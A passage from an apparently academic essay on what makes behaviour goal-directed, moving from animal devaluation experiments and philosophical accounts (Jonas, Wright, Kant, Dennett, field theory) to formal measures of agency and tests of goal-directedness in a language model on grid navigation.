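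Rats often pass this test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers, each paired with a different food. The experimenters devalued one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. In the first five minutes back at the levers, with no food delivered, the rats pressed less for the devalued food than for the other one (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). Sluggishness after a large meal would not easily explain this result, because the same rats still favoured the other lever.

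*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* uses a simple index to measure the effect:

(V − D)/(V + D)

Here *V* is the number of presses on the lever for the food that has kept its value, and *D* is the number on the lever for the devalued food. A rat that presses 60 times for the valued food and 20 times for the devalued one scores 40/80 = 0.5. A rat that presses both levers equally often scores 0, and one that presses only the lever for the valued food scores 1.

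Other rats fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating sugar pellets ate far fewer of them, but they pressed as much as healthy rats did when no pellets came (p > 0.40). The illness had therefore changed what the pellets were worth to them, but they pressed less than the healthy rats only once pressing produced pellets again (F(1,18) = 19.31). *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* found the same insensitivity after long training with sweetened alcohol as the reward. Devaluation had no significant effect on unrewarded pressing in either of two groups trained on different schedules (p = 0.35 and 0.66), or in a third group that worked for sugar without alcohol (p = 0.85).

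A single rat can do both at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, devaluing the food did not reduce the rats' lever pressing, but they made fewer visits to the tray where the food used to arrive (F(1,28) = 10.576, p < 0.01). So there may be no single answer to whether a rat is pursuing food, because the answer can differ from one of its actions to another.

These experiments help with Scheffler's problem of multiple goals. Two rats with identical records of pressing can have different goals, and devaluation reveals the difference. A rat that presses more for the food it still likes is also in the salmon's position, because no food is coming while it presses.

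A rat that fails the test may still have a goal. Like the animal that switches paws when one is sore, it might do whatever gets the lever down. Getting the lever down could then be the goal of its movements, even though food is not. Psychologists use "goal-directed" more narrowly than Mayr or Nagel did. Okasha notes that an insect's flight towards a light is goal-directed by Mayr's and Nagel's definitions, but that psychologists in this field class it as mere instinct.

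Dickinson's definition is also narrow. He requires a goal-directed action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which devaluation tests, and to the causal link between action and outcome. If the experimenter suddenly makes food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason about what would happen if it acted differently. He prefers a vaguer standard, that behaviour must be so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation is feasible.

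By that standard, there is a good case that scrub jays represent their goals. They hide food for later, and if other birds are watching, they wait or choose a place that the others can't see. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argued in 2006 that explanations without beliefs, desires and memories fail to account for this. Such an argument is vulnerable because someone may still think of a simpler explanation that works.

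### The spider that takes detours

*Portia* spiders hunt other spiders, and they show how easily people can overlook a simple explanation. When something blocks their way to their prey, they take a detour, even if they lose sight of the prey for a while, so they would pass the test that James set for Romeo. Before setting off, they seem to scan the ground carefully, as if working out a route.

Okasha, who takes the spider example from Louise Barrett's 2011 book *Beyond the Brain*, reports that experiments found no planning. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction by a rule of thumb that depends on whether it sees horizontal lines. In its surroundings, this rule leads it along the most direct route to the prey. Okasha concludes that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires would make the spider harder to understand.

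Although the rule explains the route, the spider may still have a representation of its prey, just as a walker who follows signposts without a plan of the route may have a definite destination in mind. An experimenter could test this with a procedure similar to devaluation, swapping the prey for a different kind while the spider can't see it. If the spider attacks the substitute exactly as it would have attacked the original, it may be using only the rule of thumb. If it hesitates, it has probably kept some record of the prey it was pursuing.

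## Whose goal it is: assigned, selected, self-produced or external

A thermostat's setting and a spider's record of its prey are both ways of holding a goal inside a system. But somebody set the thermostat for their own comfort, whereas nobody sent the spider after its prey. A goal can therefore be called "intrinsic" in two senses: because it operates inside the system, or because it belongs to the system rather than to somebody else.

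The mechanism that pursues a goal can be separate from the person who has the goal. Someone who sets an alarm clock has the goal of waking at six, but the clock pursues that goal overnight.

The homing torpedo passes the first test, because it keeps correcting its course without help from its crew. That was enough for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow to contrast it with a gun. Nahas uses "intrinsic" in the second sense. A knife's purpose comes from whoever made it or uses it, whereas organisms seem directed towards their own growth, survival and reproduction by their own activity. By this standard the torpedo looks more like the knife, because a navy chose its target and hitting that target destroys the torpedo. If a technician reset it to chase fishing boats, that would be a problem for the navy, but it isn't obvious that anything would have gone wrong for the torpedo.

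### Carrying out a purpose and having one

In the early 1950s, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made this distinction central to a critique of cybernetics.

1. A thing can carry out a purpose that belongs to something else, as a hammer does.
2. Feedback connects sensing to movement. This explains how a thing carries out a purpose, but not whose purpose it is.
3. To have a purpose of its own, a thing must also need or want something. An animal that sees food moves towards it because it is hungry.
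4. Living things have needs because they must keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off.
5. So the torpedo needs nothing, and the purpose it carries out belongs to the people who built and launched it.

A defender of mechanism can accept the first two premises and ask what "need" means in the third. If it means a feeling, then bacteria have purposes only if they have feelings. Jonas credited even the simplest organisms with a rudimentary inner life, but it is hard to see what could count as evidence for this. If a need is only something a system must get to go on existing, a machine could have one. For example, a robot might collect scrap metal, make its own replacement parts from it and fall apart within a week if it found none. The fourth premise, though true of torpedoes, would be false of such a robot.

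I think this is the best reply to Jonas, but it shows only that a machine could have its own goals, not that the torpedo does.

The mechanist can also object to the idea that a goal is a system's own only if it originated in that system. According to Nahas, the critics' central claim is that goals must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe them. But breeders gave sheepdogs their interest in sheep and shepherds trained them to use it, and the dog in the field is surely pursuing a goal of its own. If the torpedo has no goal of its own, the reason can't simply be that the goal came from somebody else.

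### Behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to do

Larry Wright, who used plankton to separate goals from functions, proposed an analysis in the 1970s that looks at why a behaviour occurs. A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

- *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The tendency exists before *G* does, so the second condition doesn't require backward causation.

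A dog learns to ring a bell by the back door. Ringing tends to make someone open the door, and the dog rings because ringing has had this effect before. If the family stopped answering, the dog would eventually stop ringing.

Natural selection can satisfy the second condition without any learning. Suppose half the insects in a population freeze when a bird lands nearby and the other half run. If 60% of the freezers and 50% of the runners survive to breed, all breeders have equally many offspring, and offspring behave like their parents, the ratio of freezers to runners grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After 20 generations there are about 38 freezers for every runner. An insect alive then probably has the tendency to freeze because freezing tended to keep its ancestors from being eaten, even if it has never met a bird.

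For a designed device, the relevant history is an engineer's choice of design. The torpedo's steering circuit turns it towards the sound of a ship because the engineer saw that such turns tend to end in a hit, and would have chosen a different circuit if they didn't.

This analysis is better at explaining what a behaviour is for than what the animal wants. A rat that presses a lever out of habit, even after the food has become disgusting to it, still presses because pressing used to bring food. By Wright's conditions it presses for the sake of the food, although it no longer wants it. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, pressing no longer brings food in that cage, so Wright's "tends" has to refer to what pressing does in the conditions under which the rat learned it.

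### An accident with no history

The torpedo that an explosion assembled in a scrapyard is a harder case for Wright, because nobody designed or trained it and it has no ancestors. If the second condition requires a history in which the behaviour came about because of its effects, the scrapyard torpedo doesn't chase ships for the sake of hitting them, while an identical one from a factory does.

If we read "because" without the history, the scrapyard torpedo counts as goal-directed, but so does the marble in the bowl. The torpedo turns left when a left turn would bring it closer to the ship, and it would have turned right if the ship had been on the other side, so it makes each turn because that turn tends to lead to a hit. Likewise, the marble rolls left when it is to the right of the bottom and right when it is to the left, each time making the movement that tends to bring it to the bottom.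 The stricter reading, which includes the history, excludes both.

Even the right sort of history may not be enough to give a system a goal. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine gas, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak tends to knock people out, and it continues because it has this effect. By Wright's conditions, the hose leaks for the sake of knocking people out. Philosophers who want to keep the historical approach therefore usually restrict the history to processes such as natural selection, in which some variants spread at the expense of others.

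That excludes the hose, but it doesn't settle whose goal the torpedo has, because Wright's conditions don't distinguish an engineer's choice from natural selection. Jonas could accept everything Wright says about the torpedo and still hold that its purpose belongs to the navy.

### Parts that produce one another

In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant offered a different way to make a purpose the system's own. He compared organisms with artifacts. As Nahas explains, Kant thought both show an intricate order that matter seems very unlikely to have produced by itself, but organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. Kant called an organism a *natural purpose* and held that each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and the watch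 can't replace a missing wheel.

Kant thought people have to judge organisms as if they were purposes, but can't know that nature really works towards ends.

His modern followers have mostly dropped this caution. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela argued in 2002 that organisms have real purposes because they are *autopoietic*, which means that they continually produce their own components and boundary. Varela had earlier treated purpose as dispensable when he worked out the idea of autopoiesis with Humberto Maturana. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes the later "organisational approach" as a reinterpretation of Kant that puts self-organisation ahead of design.

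Mossio and Bich (2014) make this approach precise in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* They hold that an organisation is teleological if the effects of its activity help determine the conditions of its own existence. The system must constrain itself through a network of interdependent constraints; a circle of causes isn't enough. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water. In a cell, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and enzymes make the material for the membrane. Both are constraints, and each exists partly because of the other. Mossio and Bich call this arrangement *closure*.

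*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses the same idea to ground functions in what an organism's parts do now. On this account, if a living cell came together by accident this morning, its membrane would already have the function of holding in the enzymes, even without any history of selection. On Wright's historical reading, the membrane would have no function yet.

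Closure also gives a reason to deny that the torpedo's goal is its own. The motor doesn't rebuild the rudder, the rudder doesn't maintain the sensor, and hitting the target does nothing to keep the torpedo in existence. This is true of both the factory torpedo and the scrapyard torpedo. The scrap-collecting robot might be closer to a cell, depending on how many of its parts it could replace.

### Why time matters

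Jonas remarked that a machine exists even when it is switched off, which points to the role of time, something a diagram of parts can leave out. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that a physical system can produce itself only over time, because its constraints act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds.

Suppose a cell has 1,000 copies of an essential enzyme and half of any batch breaks down every hour. If production stops, about 31 copies remain after five hours. To keep 1,000, the cell has to make about 693 new ones every hour, and the machinery that makes them also decays. A torpedo in storage corrodes too, but slowly enough to stay usable for years without doing anything to maintain itself.

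López-Díaz and Gershenson use their model to separate four properties that people often run together:

- *Autonomy* is the regeneration of a system's own essential constraints while it exchanges matter with its surroundings.
- *Goal-directedness* is maintenance that favours the system's continued viability.
- *Agency* begins when the system uses an internal capacity to anticipate, and changes how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.
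- *Open-endedness* is the ability to rebuild the variables, measurements and norms that define what it will take to remain viable.

They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the norms for their persistence have different origins. A user assigns the thermostat's norms, while the cell's come from the processes that keep it going. They don't claim that this contrast alone separates every organism from every possible machine, so the robot's norms could still arise the way the cell's do.

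This is a narrower use of "goal-directed" than Nagel's or Mayr's. A cat playing with a ball of wool is trying to catch it, even if catching it does nothing for the cat's viability. Play may keep the cat in practice for hunting, but if such an indirect link to viability counts, almost any behaviour could have one. The four properties are more useful for asking why a system has goals of its own than for working out what a particular movement is aimed at.

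### A flame and a bee

A candle flame also helps to keep itself going, though hardly anyone thinks it is trying to stay alight. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, more heat turns it to vapour, and the vapour burns. The rising hot gas pulls in fresh air from below. If a light draught bends the flame, it straightens again.

Defenders of the organisational account usually answer that the flame has too little internal structure. Mossio and colleagues require a self-maintaining system to be *differentiated*, with distinct parts that make distinct contributions. The flame didn't make its wick, and it slowly destroys both the wick and the candle. But the airflow is arguably a constraint that the flame does produce. Mossio and Bich think closure is very unlikely outside biology, but they accept that simpler kinds of self-determination in self-organising physical systems remain controversial.

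Miguel García-Valdecasas raises the same difficulty using the example of autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction makes a product that speeds up the reaction. He argues that autocatalytic processes meet the definition of autopoiesis without being teleological. He also thinks that accounts based on closure or autonomy fail to specify the norms that a teleological system should follow.

Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, accepts that closure, with its focus on self-production, is too narrow a foundation for teleology. He would base teleology instead on an organism's ability to control its internal dynamics and behaviour in ways that maintain it. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, produces very little of the enzyme that digests lactose unless lactose is present. A mutation in the protein that responds to lactose can disrupt this control, so that the cell produces the enzyme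 all the time but can still make and use it. A flame also shrinks when wax runs short, but only because there is less to burn, and there is no separate signal about the wax that could be blocked without changing the supply. Bich's revision therefore excludes the flame for much the same reason that blocking a signal excluded the spring. It also brings the organisational approach closer to the control theory that Jonas criticised.

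The honeybee raises the opposite problem. When a worker stings a mammal, its barbed sting catches in the skin, part of its abdomen tears away, and the bee dies. The sting still looks much more like a success than like the disastrous mistake it would be if the bee's goals all served its own continued existence.

Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than a single organism, such as symbioses and ecosystems, might have closure. One could make the same case for a colony, and the sting would then help to maintain the colony. But this makes defence the colony's goal and leaves it unclear whether the bee has a goal. It also doesn't apply to a female octopus that stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, because she has no colony.

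Wright's analysis easily explains both animals' behaviour by its evolutionary history. Workers sting because colonies with stinging workers survived to produce more colonies, and octopuses guard their eggs because guarded eggs were more likely to hatch. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, reject this kind of explanation. They treat goals as temporary attractors in the patterns that link sensing to movement, and relate them as means and ends to maintaining those patterns as a whole. This gives behaviour some independence from survival, but a sting that kills the bee also ends those patterns.

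Nahas's own proposal does better here. He argues that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of its many activities over its whole life cycle. Guarding eggs until death is part of an octopus's way of life, so it can be the octopus's own goal even though it doesn't keep her alive. But the proposal needs a criterion for which systems have a way of life, because otherwise someone might say that a candle's way of life is to burn down to its holder. Nahas accepts that the ecological account he builds on risks leaving the conditions for agency underspecified.

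### Guidance from outside

On all these accounts, something about the system or its past makes a goal its own. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, think this mistake began with Aristotle, who held that people direct artifacts from outside while natural things have an inner source of change. Building on McShea's theory of larger structures, or *fields*, they hold that guidance always comes from outside the system.

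A young sunflower follows the sun from east to west during the day. Although it has an internal clock, it stops turning in a greenhouse with a fixed light. Light is also the field that guides a moth around a bulb, while the earth's magnetic field guides some sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound of its target. Fields needn't be continuous or even simple. For example, the laws and conventions about paying for gum at a petrol station make up a social field.

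Babcock and McShea separate guidance from mechanism. The torpedo needs its electronics to turn, but they contain no information about where the ship is until the sound arrives, so an engineer who took the torpedo apart could not learn which way it will turn next. Whatever guides a system must have access to information about the goal, and in these cases only the field does. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) accordingly starts from the failure of mechanistic explanations to make sense of goal-directed systems.

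They recognise that genes and intentions look like counterexamples. About genes, they argue that no molecule in a cell contains a map of the body. Cells instead get their position from chemical gradients across the embryo, and in sea urchins one such gradient seems to guide the cells that form the skeleton. This fits Driesch's experiments well. Without such larger structures to guide it, each cell would need instructions for every move it might have to make, like a self-driving car programmed in advance with every turn of every possible trip.

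Babcock and McShea's account of intentions draws on David Hume, who held that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who wants bread may start thinking about car keys, then about the car dealer, and then spend twenty minutes on the phone, but the desire keeps bringing their thoughts back to bread. Babcock and McShea suggest that the desire surrounds conscious thought and steers it as an electric field steers a charged particle. They admit that neuroscience hasn't worked out how intentions drive thought, so their account is more a hypothesis about the brain than a finding.

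Both answers use the word "external" loosely. The gradients are inside the embryo and the desire is inside the person's head, so they are external only in that they are larger than the cells or thoughts they guide. Babcock and McShea reply that the gradients came from natural selection, and so ultimately from the ecology around the species. This may be true, but it is a claim about history, much like Wright's, and doesn't show that what guides the embryo now is outside it.

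The theory may also include too much. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, count a balloon's skin as a field for the helium atoms inside, which move freely while the balloon carries them around a room. An atom will stay with the balloon from any starting point inside it, yet it would be strange to say that the atom is pursuing the balloon. Babcock and McShea say that they are reporting a regularity, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions for a goal. That protects them from some counterexamples, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that nothing is ever directed internally.

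A more serious objection is that a field can give a system directions without giving it a goal. Babcock and McShea themselves imagine an organism that seeks light when young but avoids the same light later, after a genetic switch has changed. They answer that there are two goal-directed systems here, and that a field in the organism's body probably controls the switch. That would explain why the switch changed, but not why the same light now sends the organism the other way. Similarly, if someone reverses two wires in a torpedo that follows a ship's sound, it will steer away from the ship even though the sound is the same.

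The conference abstract *Field goals* gives a self-driving car as another example, with satellite signals as the field that guides it to its destination. But two cars side by side can receive the same signals and drive to different towns because they have different addresses stored. Babcock and McShea could reply that the passengers' intentions are the larger field, but if a passenger types in the address and gets out, the car will still drive there. The goal operates inside the car, although only the passenger wanted anything there.

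## Goals as the observer's best model, and attempts to measure them

If a self-driving car meets a closed road, turns round and takes the next road to the same town, an observer who can't see the address stored in the car can still predict its next few turns by assuming that it is trying to get there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have a goal is to be reliably predictable in this way, as an agent that wants something and acts sensibly to get it.

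### Dennett's stances

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of physics and what one knows about the thing's physical makeup. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as its designer intended, such as that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, gives it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and works out what such an agent would do.

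Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A game-playing computer is easier to describe by its goal. The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win" is much shorter, and although it doesn't single out one move, it rules out many bad ones. A thermostat falls between the two, because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is colder than the setting", and the goal, "keep the room close to the setting", are about equally simple.

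This view avoids some problems with other accounts. The torpedo assembled by an explosion in a scrapyard has no designer, ancestors or needs, but sailors who assume it is hunting them will predict its turns correctly. The salmon also keeps its goal after its stream dries up, as long as observers can still use that goal to predict which fork of the river it will take.

Dennett argued in 1983 that the intentional stance helps people who study animals because it suggests testable hypotheses. Okasha gives the example of piping plovers, which pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. If a plover wants to lead the predator away, it should adjust its display to what the predator does. Ristau found that the display is highly sensitive to the predator's position and movement.

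### Patterns, projections and inner causes

Saying that a marble wants to be at the bottom of its bowl also predicts where it will stop. Dennett can reply that the physical description is already short, so talk of wanting adds nothing to it. But then whether something has a goal seems to depend on who is predicting. A being with unlimited computing power could predict what people do from physics alone, and it would be odd if this meant that people had no goals.

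Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, interpret the intentional stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett's own position was milder. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anybody notices the pattern. A being that followed every atom of the self-driving car could predict its route exactly and still miss that the car would have reached the same town by any of several other roads.

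Okasha's projectivist suggestion is different. He proposes that the processes people call goal-directed may share only the reaction they provoke in us. They strike us as resembling what we would see if the system were consciously aiming at something, or if somebody with an aim had designed it. He gives three reasons to take this seriously:

- Biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", although they use "function" all the time.
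- The processes have little in common. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help anyone understand how a salmon finds its stream.
- Many experiments suggest that people are inclined from a young age to see purpose where there is none.

As Okasha accepts, the missing vocabulary doesn't prove much. The variety of the processes is a better argument, but not conclusive, because different processes can serve the same function. Mercury and electrical thermometers work in quite different ways, for example, but both measure temperature. A bias towards seeing purpose explains why people see too much of it, but doesn't show that there is none.

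One version of projectivism treats talk of goals as an anthropomorphic habit that science should drop, while another keeps it as a useful way to think, even if it is not literally true. The second version is close to Dennett's view in practice, but Dennett wouldn't say that talk of goals is not literally true, because he saw no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving in every respect as if one did.

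A realist says that something inside a system determines whether it has goals or only seems to. Okasha thinks this view is defensible only if goal-directed processes share some internal mechanism, most plausibly the kind of inner representation he proposes. If the AlphaGo network's moves are good enough, Dennett can say that it is trying to win. A realist would want to know whether anything in the network represents winning, or whether it has only a vast number of habits that happen to suit the game. Okasha points out that no behavioural experiment could separate genuine goals from perfect imitations of them, so this part of the dispute is philosophical. He adds that Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line between the two, but that some cases would still be clear.

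### A contest between two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turned the physical and intentional stances into two kinds of statistical model. They describe a *device* directly by a rule that gives an output for each input. They describe an *agent* by the function it optimises, and work out its outputs from that. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

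Here *A* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent models, weighted by their priors, and *D* is the same average for the device models. If *A* is 0.02 and *D* is 0.005, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.8.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually made the best move towards it. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

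| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path is also attributed to an agent, because a simple rule would have been unlikely to reach that balloon. Neither description predicts random moves well, but the device description is favoured, with a probability of 0.92.

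In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent models scored 92.14 and the device models 64.49, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally change their goals, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the same path became strong evidence of an agent.

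The result also depends on the prior weight given to each description. In the general version of the theory, a device's prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. But any agent is also a device, because a program can contain both the goal and a planner. If the planner takes *c* bits, the agent description can never be favoured by more than a factor of about 2ᶜ, and *c* depends on the programming language. Orseau and colleagues consider a different prior that also penalises slow programs. Almost anything may then look like an agent, because this prior doesn't penalise agent models for their planning, so they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. They call the final probability "subjective" and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

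### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is in an optimal position for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would choose their actions differently if those actions had different effects.

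Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in one of the two outer squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it may slip and go the other way. One can work out the better choice from the chance that the mouse goes the way it meant to and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

| Goes where it meant to | Cheese on the right | Gets cheese by choosing right | Gets cheese by choosing left |
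|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

An experimenter changes the ice or where the cheese usually is, gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change, and sees whether its choice changes. If the mouse goes right in the first and last cases and left in the others, its choices depend on their consequences.

Two further interventions show what the mouse's goal is. The first makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. The second removes all effects of the mouse's choices. If the mouse still adapts, it was not adapting for the sake of those effects.

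Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, given several assumptions. The strongest is that every agent chooses optimally after every intervention. Real mice don't, so a mouse that fails to adapt may have no goal, may not have noticed the change, or may learn slowly.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea that a goal is real to the extent that it helps to predict, and make it a matter of degree. To use a goal for prediction, one has to say how an agent with that goal would behave, and agents differ in competence. So for every level of success an agent could have, they take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in every other way. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. The score is how much better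 the best of these policies predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does:

MEG = max over m of E[Σ (ln m(D | s) − ln(1/n))]

Here *m* is one of these maximally random policies, *D* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, and *E* is the average over what the system actually does.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. A model that predicts a move towards the cheese with probability *q* scores

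p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q) + ln 2

where *p* is how often the mouse really goes that way. The score is highest when q = p. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the first two terms are zero and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, they come to −0.50 and the score is about 0.19. If it does so half the time, they come to −0.69 and the score is 0.

The measure doesn't depend on the units of value, so doubling what the cheese is worth to the mouse doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

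If nobody knows the goal, one can choose a variable, such as the mouse's final position, and search for the function of that variable that gives the highest score. The choice matters because every deterministic system can get the maximum score if the variable is its own actions. This is the old trick of finding an objective for any trajectory, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals over variables that exclude the actions.

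Their experiments show that the search can select a narrower goal than the one a policy was optimising. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, they computed optimal policies for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares. The scores with respect to the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. These scores mostly fell as the region grew, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. The scores for the best goal the search found stayed between about 32 and 35. Even with four goal squares available, the policy headed for the nearest ones, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its behaviour better than "reach any of the four".

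### The marble and the thermostat again

The simplest way to apply *Agents and Devices* to the marble in honey is to record only whether it moves left or right each second. A device rule ("if the bottom is to the left, move left") and a goal ("be at the bottom") both predict every move. The probability that the marble is an agent is one half if the two descriptions are equally long, and one ninth if the device rule is three bits shorter. If the observer also records distances, the marble is classed as a device, because the rule "halve the distance every second" predicts 8, 4, 2 and 1 centimetres exactly, while the goal doesn't determine the speed. The classification therefore depends on what the observer chooses to record.

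The more things a thermostat can do, the stronger the case for describing it as an agent. If it also ran a cooler and opened the blinds, the list of rules needed to describe it would get longer, but the description of its goal would not.

The marble fails Kenton and colleagues' criterion because it responds to the slope and not to the effects of rolling. It might seem to meet the criterion, since it rolls the other way if someone bends the bowl so that its lowest point is on the other side. But on a sloping belt that always carries it back to where it started, the marble would still roll down whichever way the belt sloped, although rolling would no longer get it any lower.

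A homing torpedo fails for the same reason. If an engineer clamps it in a tank and plays the sound of a ship, the rudder still turns towards the sound, even though turning has no effect. Kenton and colleagues say that an ordinary thermostat is not an agent either. If somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, a marble together with a potter who shaped its bowl to keep marbles in the middle also counts as an agent. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

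It also depends on a distinction between ordinary variables and *mechanisms*, which determine how one variable affects another. Kenton and colleagues leave this distinction undefined. MacDermott and colleagues show that in the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent if we treat the position of the cheese as a mechanism but finds none if we treat it as an ordinary variable, even though the mouse and the cheese are the same in both cases.

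The maximum entropy measure works without that distinction but requires a list of options. The next table applies the measure to a single decision. The marble is equally likely to start on either side of the bottom, and the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm.

| System | Options | Score |
|---|---|---|
| marble that rolls towards the bottom | left, right | 0.69 |
| the same marble | left, right, stay | 1.10 |
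| the same marble | only the move that physics allows | 0 |
| working thermostat | heat, don't heat | 0.69 |
| thermostat wired backwards | heat, don't heat | 0.69 |
| working thermostat, heater unplugged | heat, don't heat | 0 |

The marble can therefore score as highly as a mouse that always finds the cheese, or score zero, depending on which options are listed for it. A marble can't choose to roll uphill, but a thermostat, given its wiring, can't choose to leave a cold room unheated either. Anyone who rejects only the marble's uphill option needs a reason to treat the two differently.

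The thermostat with the unplugged heater scores 0 because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, a system cannot score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. Yet the thermostat is still calling for heat. They say that the score measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. This is the right way to read a zero, but it means that the score is not the same thing as having a goal.

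### Testing language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to large language models. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. In 2025 Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two by assessing how fully a model uses its abilities on the task. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Everitt and colleagues first estimate a model's capabilities in controlled environments and then compute the best behaviour those capabilities allow.

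Suppose a task has two steps, and a model completes each one 90% of the time when given that step on its own. It should then complete both about 81% of the time. If it succeeds in 80% of full tasks, almost all of its failures come from limited ability. If it succeeds in only 40%, its ability at the separate steps can't explain the shortfall. Limited ability could still be the cause, because combining steps is an ability too.

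In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was measurably distinct from performance and generalised across tasks. Arghal, Chen and colleagues instead look inside a model to check whether its mistakes make sense given what it seems to believe.

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids had five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six densities of walls, from open floor to a maze. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

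The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was always right on open floors and right 66.6% of the time in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. These changes test plasticity, and the result suggests that the model was not relying on a few familiar layouts.

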